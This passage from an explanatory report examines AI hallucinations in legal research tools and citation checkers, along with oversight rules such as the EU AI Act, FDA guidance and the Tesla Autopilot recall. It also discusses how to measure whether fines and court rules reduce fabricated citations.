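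### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research three times, so the first version of the study covered only the company's more limited product, Ask Practical Law AI. A spokesperson objected that this kind of legal research was "not its intended use" and recommended the Westlaw tool, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The company then allowed access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

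In June 2024 Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior one had settled disagreements. The company also objected that the study included types of question it rarely or never saw. This objection is partly fair, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and wrote that their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use. But Thomson Reuters did not publish its test questions or answers with the reply, so nobody outside the company could check the 90% figure. Even if the figure is right, about one answer in ten was wrong in a product that lawyers buy for its reliability.

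LexisNexis came out ahead in the comparison and promoted the result. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company explained that its promise was "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. By this definition, a citation counts as hallucination-free if its link leads to a real document. When the researchers asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

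Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw at Thomson Reuters, shared the researchers' dislike of narrow definitions. He argued that companies should talk about "errors", because customers care at least as much about wrong statements from real cases as about invented ones. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) also wrote that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors. He thought they would, because the lawyers his company consulted before the launch said they would never trust an AI answer without reading the sources.

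Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that in October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Newer tests of the same products

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer features that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and checked the answers against a survey that takes government lawyers more than six months to compile. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%.

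The two products erred in opposite directions. Westlaw's found 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were right 69% of the time, but it missed 71% of the provisions. A lawyer can catch a wrong "yes" by opening the cited statute, but there is no citation to check when the tool misses a provision. Experiments on automation bias found that training did not help people notice such omissions.

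A research tool called STARA scored 83%, but some of the researchers who tested it had helped build it. They checked its apparent errors and found that the government lawyers had missed provisions in several states. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial products, some of whose apparent errors may also have been correct answers, so those products' scores should be compared with STARA's original 83%. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background that the other systems received.

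Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, found a more favourable result. Its *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions to ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored within four points of each other and above the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi, one of the vendors, reported 80% accuracy for its product and 71% for the lawyers.

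Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis appears in those results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its scores published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make the industry's tools look better than they are. Buyers could counter this by requiring in their contracts that independent test results be published.

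### Automated citation checkers

A separate program could check what a drafting tool writes. This would be especially useful because drafting tools haven't steadily improved, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). The paper tested eight models that had each been ChatGPT's free default on the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of citations that were invented or attached to the wrong case name fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

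To test automated checkers, Liu and colleagues took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 case summaries written by language models, most of which were wrong. GPT-5 with access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, found the most errors (84%), but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a commercial program running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. In an ordinary brief, where far fewer citations are false, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

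GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations, in which the researchers had replaced a word or two with synonyms. Paul Wilkins's brief in Louisiana contained errors of this kind. The program found 83% of the misstated holdings but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, mainly because many free copies of judgments lack the official page numbers.

Incomplete databases also cause false alarms. The test included 132 real citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 searched elsewhere and flagged 25%. Lawyers with a Westlaw subscription can check such citations in a minute, but many self-represented litigants can't. In Canada, the free service CanLII has nearly all court judgments since 2001, so a checker built on it would have fewer gaps. Making American case law freely available in the same way would improve every checker, even without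 advances in AI.

A tool that checks only whether cited cases exist would miss a large share of known errors. By mid-October 2026, Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,203 court matters, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that developers should test whether the cited source supports each important claim for the relevant jurisdiction and date.

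### When the right case is missing

A good checker also has to recognise when none of the available sources supports a claim. Language models are bad at abstention, which means declining to answer when they lack an adequate basis. One reason is how developers score them. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing raises a model's expected score even when the guess is probably wrong.

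Demir tested abstention on 5,314 passages from American judgments. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick which of five holdings the court attributed to that case. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, "none of these".

The six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the correct holding was listed, compared with at most 8% for any generative model.

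The table applies these rates to an imaginary brief with 60 citations, three of which don't support the claims they accompany. This is only an illustration, since checking a citation differs from picking one from a list.

| Model | Bad citations caught (of 3) | Bad citations missed | Good citations flagged (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.1 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
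| pplx-decider | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Compared with Gemini, Jev would catch one more bad citation in every four or five briefs and wrongly flag about twelve more good ones in each brief. At five minutes per citation and $300 an hour, checking those extra false alarms would cost about $310 a brief, or roughly $1,360 for each additional bad citation caught. A firm might consider this good value for a court filing, but it would probably be a waste for an internal memo. Demir argues that the lawyer, not the vendor, should make this choice. Decision models let the lawyer do so because a user can set how high the probability of "none" must be before the program flags a citation.

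If only two of Jev's 17 flags are right, people may also start dismissing its flags without looking, as they do with other alarms that are usually false. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, would raise so few flags that a careless lawyer could assume a brief was sound when nearly all its bad citations remained.

Combining two models may work better than choosing one. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, and correct answers barely changed, but the share of passages needlessly sent to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

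The generative models in the study were mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so larger models might do better. But every model missed at least 30% of the absent authorities, which is far too many for a checker that clears a brief without human review. The Tenth Circuit and California will require a person to check every authority, but a checker can help that person decide where to spend the most time.

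### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Developers can choose whether to make these improvements unless a law or a customer requires them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit, and divides the work of human oversight between the provider that develops a system and the organisation that uses it.

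The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the user to take, or both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
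- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation using a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

The duty concerning automation bias is one of the weaker parts of the list, because a provider might argue that an on-screen warning keeps people "aware", and the experiments on warnings suggest that awareness often doesn't change behaviour. Gultekin-Várkonyi fears that the Act's guarantees will remain "largely formal" unless people have effective ways to scrutinise AI output. The Act is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent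 people have separately confirmed it.

The Act also leaves out most of the tools discussed here. It treats AI as high-risk when a court uses it to research and interpret the law, but not when a lawyer uses a similar product to write a brief. It generally does not cover a consultant's use of a chatbot to format references either.

Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses, but the Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028.

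One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). The European Commission had wanted the supporting standards by April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency procedures to speed up the work, aiming to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standard could make Article 14 much stronger if it requires developers to test whether real users catch the system's errors, but could leave it weak if developers can comply by adding a paragraph to the manual.

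### ISO/IEC 42001 and the FDA's guidance

Companies can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. To be certified, they must set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, train staff, and audit themselves. An annex lists controls, such as those for responsible use, event logs and telling people about incidents. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

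The most relevant part of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation, after something goes wrong, to deal with the problem, look for its cause, consider whether similar problems exist elsewhere, and review whether the correction worked. If Deloitte had applied this process to its Australian report, it would have had to ask which other reports needed checking, as the Department of Finance later did. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so an auditor can certify a company's system for managing AI even if its chatbot gives inaccurate answers.

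Under a 2016 American law, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so the colonoscopy tools in the Polish study would not qualify for the exemption.

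In guidance from September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, wrote that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of several options, and when a clinician has little time to consider other information. The agency recommended that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in tests.

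The FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software just for giving a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions generally remains a device, because the clinician has no time to review its reasoning. Treating urgent decisions differently makes sense in medicine and would be useful elsewhere, since a lawyer with an overnight deadline is also more likely to accept what a chatbot wrote. The weakness of this approach is that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may still not do it.

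### The recall of Tesla's Autopilot

Driver assistance is a rare case in which a regulator made a company change a product because people relied on it too much. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In May 2016, a driver using it near Williston, Florida, died when his car hit a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

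The NTSB, which also investigated the Asiana crash, concluded in 2017 that the driver had relied on the automation too much and that Tesla's design had allowed him to. It gave Tesla and five other carmakers two recommendations:

1. Limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.
2. Find a better way to detect whether the driver is paying attention, and alert drivers who aren't.

By February 2020, when the NTSB discussed another fatal Autopilot crash in California, the other five companies had replied but Tesla had not. As in the Asiana case, the board couldn't compel anyone to act.

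The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using driver assistance had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it didn't accept the agency's analysis. The official defect was that the controls on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers.

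As the remedy, Tesla sent the cars a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended people from using automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to respond. Drivers could still use automatic steering on roads it wasn't designed for, so the update did more to address the NTSB's second recommendation, on monitoring drivers' attention, than its first, on limiting where the system could be used.

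NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The agency immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing, and soon counted 20 such crashes. It also questioned why part of the remedy required the owner's consent and why drivers could easily reverse it. The second inquiry was still open in late 2025.

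A count of twenty crashes doesn't show whether the update helped, since that depends on how far the updated cars had travelled and how often they would have crashed without it. But a reversible remedy is open to objection even without crash statistics, because the drivers most likely to switch off a reminder are probably those who need it.

The case also shows that a product can be slow to change even when its fault is well documented. More than six years passed between the NTSB's recommendations and the recall, though the update itself reached most cars within weeks, faster than a regulator could have retrained two million drivers. Chatbot developers can also update their products for everyone at once, but no regulator has comparable power to order a recall if lawyers trust a chatbot too much.

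### Whether safer tools lead to less checking

Some people object that better tools may not reduce harm, because users will check them less. Evidence on complacency supports the claim about checking, since people watch a machine less closely when it usually works. Whether harm rises or falls depends on how much checking declines compared with the error rate. Suppose that 5% of a tool's citations are false and a lawyer checks 90% of all its citations. Then 0.5% of the citations in the filed brief are false. If a new version gets only 1% of citations wrong but the lawyer checks only half of them, the result is again 0.5%. If the lawyer checks fewer than half, a larger share of the citations in the brief will be false than with the old version.

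If a tool improves enough, fewer errors get through even when people check less. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's citation error rate fell from about 25% to 1.23% in its best period. A lawyer using the older model would have had to check 95% of the citations to do as well as one who used the newer model and checked nothing. A better tool has almost no downside for people who would never have checked, such as self-represented litigants who don't know that chatbots invent cases.

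More accurate tools still wouldn't make unchecked briefs acceptable to a court, since even an error rate of about 1% would put a false citation in many long briefs. The remaining errors may also be harder to find. As tools stop inventing cases, a larger share of their mistakes will be misdescriptions of real cases, which lawyers can find only by reading the judgment. They will then have to work harder to find errors they have less reason to expect.

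It applies less to products that make checking easier, or make it harder to skip. A research tool can show the relevant paragraph of the judgment next to each claim, so that readers can compare them in seconds. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes this approach with summaries of witness testimony. Its tool is designed to point out unsupported claims and omitted facts, on the assumption that the summaries will contain errors. The risk is that readers may look only where the tool points, as the endoscopists in Poland may have done.

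A tool could also refuse to export a brief until someone has opened every source, but a lawyer could click through 58 judgments in two minutes without reading them. Research on drivers suggests that people would find ways around such a check. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reported that 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month learned the timing of its attention reminders and responded just in time to stop them from escalating.

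Airport security uses a method that is harder to evade. X-ray machines occasionally insert an image of a weapon into the picture of an ordinary bag, then display a message that it was a test. A drafting tool could insert false citations in the same way, provided it reliably removed them before filing. Reviewers would then have a reason to keep checking, and the firm could measure how many errors they catch.

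Vendors have little commercial reason to add extra checks to their tools. Dahn wrote that customers praised Westlaw's tool because it "saves hours". A competitor that skipped the checks would save them more time. If a regulator or a large group of buyers required the same checks of every product, no vendor would lose customers by adding them.

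## Measuring whether errors become rarer

A regulator that made every vendor add such checks would still need to find out whether fewer false statements got through. Courts and firms need to find out the same about their fines, rules and checking procedures. Most of them can't, just as American aviation regulators can't tell whether their advice led pilots to fly by hand more often. In law, people usually judge progress by the number of decisions in which a court has discussed AI hallucinations, and the best-known count is Damien Charlotin's.

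### What enters Charlotin's database

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin lists decisions by courts and tribunals around the world. The court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and must have discussed the use of AI more than in passing. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". He records who used AI, what was false and what the court did about it, and anyone can download the data.

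Some entries are hard to fit to these criteria. In one, a Brazilian lawyer sent an electoral court a fable written with ChatGPT. The *Law Society Gazette* reported another incident, in Manchester, but Charlotin isn't sure a formal decision exists. In a Kansas case, the court gave a warning without establishing whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's checking program found at least two.

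Readers send in many of the cases. In a copy of the database from early 2026, Charlotin credited one reader, Jesse Schaefer, with sending in ten decisions dated between 15 and 23 January. If a few active readers stopped sending in cases, the count would grow more slowly even if lawyers filed as many false citations as before.

The database can't include errors that nobody noticed, and it normally leaves out those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. It also misses some published decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared it with Lexis and Westlaw, the two main legal databases, whose publishers attach a warning to decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, Lexis had 889 and Westlaw had 797. Most of the gap between Charlotin's database and Westlaw came from state courts,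 where Charlotin had about 340 cases and Westlaw had 152. In federal courts, Charlotin had about 720 and Westlaw had 645.

Comparing two of these lists case by case would give a rough estimate of how many decisions both had missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and count how many in a second catch are marked. If 700 of Westlaw's 797 cases also appeared among Charlotin's 1,058 (the 700 is invented), the estimated total would be 1,058 × 797 / 700, or about 1,205. The real total would probably be higher, because well-publicised cases tend to get onto both lists. Even a complete list would leave out the false citations that no court wrote about.

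### How fast the count has grown

In early June 2025, eDiscovery Today (2025) reported 149 decisions in the database. By late December there were 712, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The later totals in the table come from Charlotin's site, the last one as reported by Vaquill, which sells legal data.

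| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The count seems to have stopped accelerating in 2026, but recent figures are always incomplete. Demir gives a slightly later total of 2,203 matters, of which 1,264 date from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The database held only 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin and his readers found nearly a quarter of the older decisions later.

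Many of the entries concern self-represented litigants, who aren't subject to bar discipline or professional training requirements. Vaquill counted the American entries in Charlotin's public file that involve lawyers, and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 466. The number rose about fifteenfold in 2025 and would slightly more than double in 2026, so it is still growing, but more slowly. If readers later find the same share of missing decisions for 2026 as for earlier years, the final figure would be closer to 615, about three times the 2025 figure.

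The total for all American parties has grown similarly. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives 526 cases for 2025 and 574 for the first half of 2026.

An entry doesn't necessarily mean the court punished anyone. Vaquill found that Charlotin had marked 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries as leading to a professional sanction. Only 117 of the 587 name the AI tool, so the data are of very little use for judging whether any particular product has become safer.

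### Who gets caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which kinds of lawyer file false citations. In October 2025 she downloaded the American entries that involved lawyers or paralegals. She removed one duplicate and two cases that actually concerned self-represented litigants, then read the court orders in the remaining 114. These cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%.

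Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up most of the list even if every lawyer were equally careful. Her figure of 90% would be evidence that small firms are more careless only if they wrote much less than 90% of the filings that lawyers prepare with AI, and nobody has measured that share.

A Canadian count depends less on readers' tips. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published decisions for discussions of AI and for the phrases judges use when they can't find a cited case. He found 111 decisions from between January 2024 and 10 March 2026: seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, a rate of about 125 a year.

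The 111 decisions mention at least 211 non-existent cases, but in 54 of the decisions the judge didn't identify the fakes, so the real number is probably higher. Macintosh Zheng repeats the search every week, which makes one year's figure more comparable with the next, though he would miss decisions that describe the problem in unusual terms. He is also building a citation checker, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

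Self-represented litigants filed the false citations in 78% of the Canadian decisions, compared with about 60% of Charlotin's American entries. In a British collection that reached 100 entries in October 2026, self-represented litigants account for 64% and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that his figures don't show which group makes more errors. The same caution applies to comparing countries. The higher Canadian share may mean that Canadian lawyers are more careful than American ones, or that more Canadians go to court without a lawyer.

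### Why a count is not a rate

The number of cases that a collector finds is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{cases found} = F \times s \times u \times d$$

$F$ is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, and $s$ is the share of these in which the AI output contains something false. $u$ is the share of those false outputs that the filer doesn't check, so the falsehood reaches the court. $d$ is the share of the filings with falsehoods that reach the court in which someone detects the falsehood and a court writes about it. The figures in this table are invented.

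| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings made with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with a false output | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those left unchecked | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| False filings that reach a court | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Share detected | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| Cases found | 50 | 200 | 40 |

The number of cases quadruples between the first and second years, even though people become half as careless, because four times as many filings involve AI and opponents and judges catch twice as large a share of the false ones. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that fines and training had failed.

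Courts would still have reason to complain in the second year, because they would receive 400 false filings, up from 200. A court should use that count to decide how many clerks it needs, while a bar association should judge whether its training works by the share that lawyers leave unchecked, which has halved.

In the third year, people are as careless as they were in the first, and there are more false filings than in either earlier year. But the count falls to 40, because only 5% of those filings lead to a decision that mentions the problem. This could happen if judges got used to false citations and stopped writing about them, or if tools invented fewer cases and misdescribed more real ones, since misdescriptions are harder to spot.

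The argument over whether fines deter lawyers depends mostly on $u$, which no count of cases can isolate.

### What surveys and tests can fill in

Surveys of lawyers are most informative about the first quantity, the use of AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a poll in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But students don't sign briefs, and the poll doesn't measure how many filings were written with AI. Once nearly every lawyer uses AI, the percentage can hardly rise, but the number of briefs written with it still can. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the total number of filings.

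Researchers can also look for signs of AI writing in the filings. *The New Pro Se* (2026) does this for a sample of 12,451 American federal civil cases in which people represented themselves, including 5,167 from after the arrival of generative AI. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, the recent ones that the researchers flagged as AI-written had a median density of legal citations 51% higher than the older ones. A document with more citations has more chances of containing a false one, so $s$ can rise even if the tool's error rate per citation stays the same.

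Laboratory tests give error rates per citation, which researchers have to convert into a rate per filing. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lowest rate that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT (1.23%), and about a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate (6.57%). Neither rate includes misquotations or misstated holdings, so the chance of any kind of error would be higher.

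The share of briefs that lawyers file unchecked is harder to estimate, because few would admit to filing one unread. An anonymous survey might help, since most peer reviewers in one admitted that they don't check references thoroughly. A firm's checking records would be better evidence, because they show how many false citations people found in drafts. The firm would also need to check drafts a second time occasionally to learn how many false citations the first checkers missed.

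Nobody knows what share of fake citations is detected, but it has probably risen. Judges have started to criticise lawyers who miss them in an opponent's filings, and lawyers can now upload a whole brief to a citation checker. Some of the growth in Charlotin's count may therefore come from better detection.

### Journals with and without an AI policy

The only large comparison of places with and without a rule on AI comes from scientific publishing. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked up the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. About 70% had one. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose their use of AI, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. The other 1,529 journals had no identifiable policy.

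He and Bu then estimated how much AI-written text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their statistical method makes an estimate for a large group of papers without classifying any single paper. The estimate rose sharply from 2023 in both groups of journals, and its monthly growth did not differ significantly between them. Three other detection methods gave similar results.

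A full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found that only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. By early 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is roughly the share of all journals that have one. If about two thirds of all the papers searched also came from such journals, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use when a journal asked them to, though 76 papers are too few to be sure.

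The study has two weaknesses as a test of the policies. First, He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so they couldn't compare papers from before and after, and some policies may have been too recent to affect papers published by June 2025. Second, authors often write a paper before they choose a journal, and send it elsewhere if the first one rejects it. If enough journals have a rule, authors may change how they write for every journal. A comparison between journals with and without a rule would then show no difference, even though the rules had worked.

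More importantly, the study measured the use of AI, not errors. Nearly all the policies allow AI for writing and editing, so unchanged use doesn't mean they failed. A policy could lead authors to check their references and halve the number of false ones without changing how many authors use a chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues' audit of references suggests that errors track AI use only loosely. arXiv subfields with more AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated references, but the correlation was moderate (0.44), so differences in AI use would account for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Other research found that AI-assisted writing spread rapidly in early 2023, whereas hallucinated references rose most steeply from mid-2024.

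Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that don't exist, an error measure that He and Bu lack. Researchers could compare this share in journals with and without a policy, before and after each policy began. That would test whether the policies reduce errors, but no one seems to have done it yet.

### How to test whether a correction worked

No published study seems to have tested a court's AI rule in this way either. The most direct method would be a random audit, in which researchers sample briefs from all those filed in a court, whether or not anyone has complained about them, and look up every citation. Because the number of briefs checked is known, the audit would give an error rate, and the result wouldn't depend on how alert judges and opposing parties are.

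The audit would have to be large, because most briefs probably contain no fabrication. If the share of briefs with a false citation fell from 2% to 1% after a new rule, researchers would need about 2,300 briefs from before the rule and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. Checking the citations by hand would take about 22,000 hours, assuming 58 citations per brief and five minutes per citation.

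A program could check for errors first, and people could then confirm what it flags. It would miss some errors, but if it missed the same share each year, the trend would still be visible. Researchers would also need a baseline from before chatbots, because people make mistakes too. When Liu and colleagues ran their checker on excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, it found more than ten citation errors that humans had made.

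Even a sound before-and-after comparison can mislead if AI use is growing everywhere, so researchers should compare a court that adopts a rule with one that doesn't. Suppose the share of briefs with a false citation rose from 2% to 2.2% in Florida after its rule took effect in June 2026, but from 2% to 3% in a neighbouring state without such a rule. Florida's rule may have prevented a further rise of 0.8 percentage points, even though the problem there got worse.

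This comparison assumes that error rates in the two states would have followed the same path without the rule, which is doubtful when a court adopts a rule because it has seen many errors. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one with or without a rule, so the rule could seem more effective than it is. Using Charlotin's count instead of an audit would introduce the opposite problem. A new rule may prompt judges to look for false citations and write about them, which could raise the count and make the rule seem harmful.

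Individual judges' standing orders would allow a fairer test. Some federal judges have an order on AI while colleagues in the same courthouse don't, and many district courts assign cases to judges at random, so lawyers in the two groups of cases should be similar on average. The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a dated list of such orders, which researchers could match with a random sample of briefs. The test would tend to understate the benefit, because some lawyers appear before judges with and without an order and may check everything once one judge requires it.

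National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the current mix of court orders has done little to stop fake citations, and calls for a nationwide rule with a stronger deterrent. Continuing cases don't prove that the orders have had little effect, since even a rule that halved the error rate would leave many cases. If a nationwide rule took effect everywhere on the same day, there would be no courts without the rule to use as a comparison. Introducing it in a few districts at a time, in random order, would provide that comparison.

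Charlotin's data do allow a rough comparison between lawyers and self-represented litigants. Bar discipline, ethics opinions and compulsory training affect only lawyers, so if these measures had made lawyers much more careful, their share of the American entries should have fallen. Lawyers accounted for about 42% of the entries involving either group in October 2025 (Pfefferkorn's figures) and 40% a year later (Vaquill's count). This gives little sign of a large improvement among lawyers alone, but lawyers may have started using AI for more of their filings over the same period, which could have hidden an improvement.

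Repeat offending is a more direct test of whether penalties deter lawyers. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one of her 114 cases, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days. Those four cases are weak evidence about deterrence, because the lawyer may have filed the later documents before any court responded to the first. Researchers should count only faulty documents that a lawyer files after being penalised.

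A fine does not always prevent another error. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* reports that a federal court in Colorado fined the lead lawyer in *Coomer v. Lindell* and his firm $3,000 in July 2025 over a document with nearly thirty defective citations. In May 2026 the court fined them another $5,000 because a later brief presented a trial court's decision as an appeals court's. The judge doubted that human error was the only cause. One case is not enough to estimate how often fines fail.

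To find out, researchers could check every filing over the next two years from all lawyers whom courts have penalised, and from similar lawyers who received only a warning. They would need to check every filing because judges probably watch sanctioned lawyers more closely and so catch more of their errors. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered one firm to certify its AI use in future filings for two years. A federal court in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach to every filing a sworn statement that he or she had personally checked each citation. Auditing the filings of a few dozen such lawyers would take much less work than checking 4,600 briefs, and would show whether the lawyers with most reason to check now do so.

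## Where errors do not lead to correction

Researchers could audit sanctioned lawyers because courts know who they are and keep everything they file. Many people who accept a false AI output leave no such trail, and their errors may never lead to any change. The cases that ended in a penalty, a refund or a new procedure mostly had five things in common:

- *A source.* Someone could compare the output with a document or fact outside the model, such as the opinion a brief claimed to quote.
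- *A motive to check.* Somebody gained by finding the error, as an opposing lawyer does.
- *A named person.* Someone had signed the work or was in charge of it, and had to explain it.
- *Power to act.* A court, client or regulator could withhold something the person wanted.
- *A complainant.* The people harmed knew about the error and had somewhere to take it.

### Errors in clinical notes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then signs. About 30% of physician practices use one, according to Columbia Nursing's *Health Care's Rush to AI Scribes Risks Patient Safety, Researchers Warn*.

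Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". Another doctor reading that note would have no reason to doubt it.

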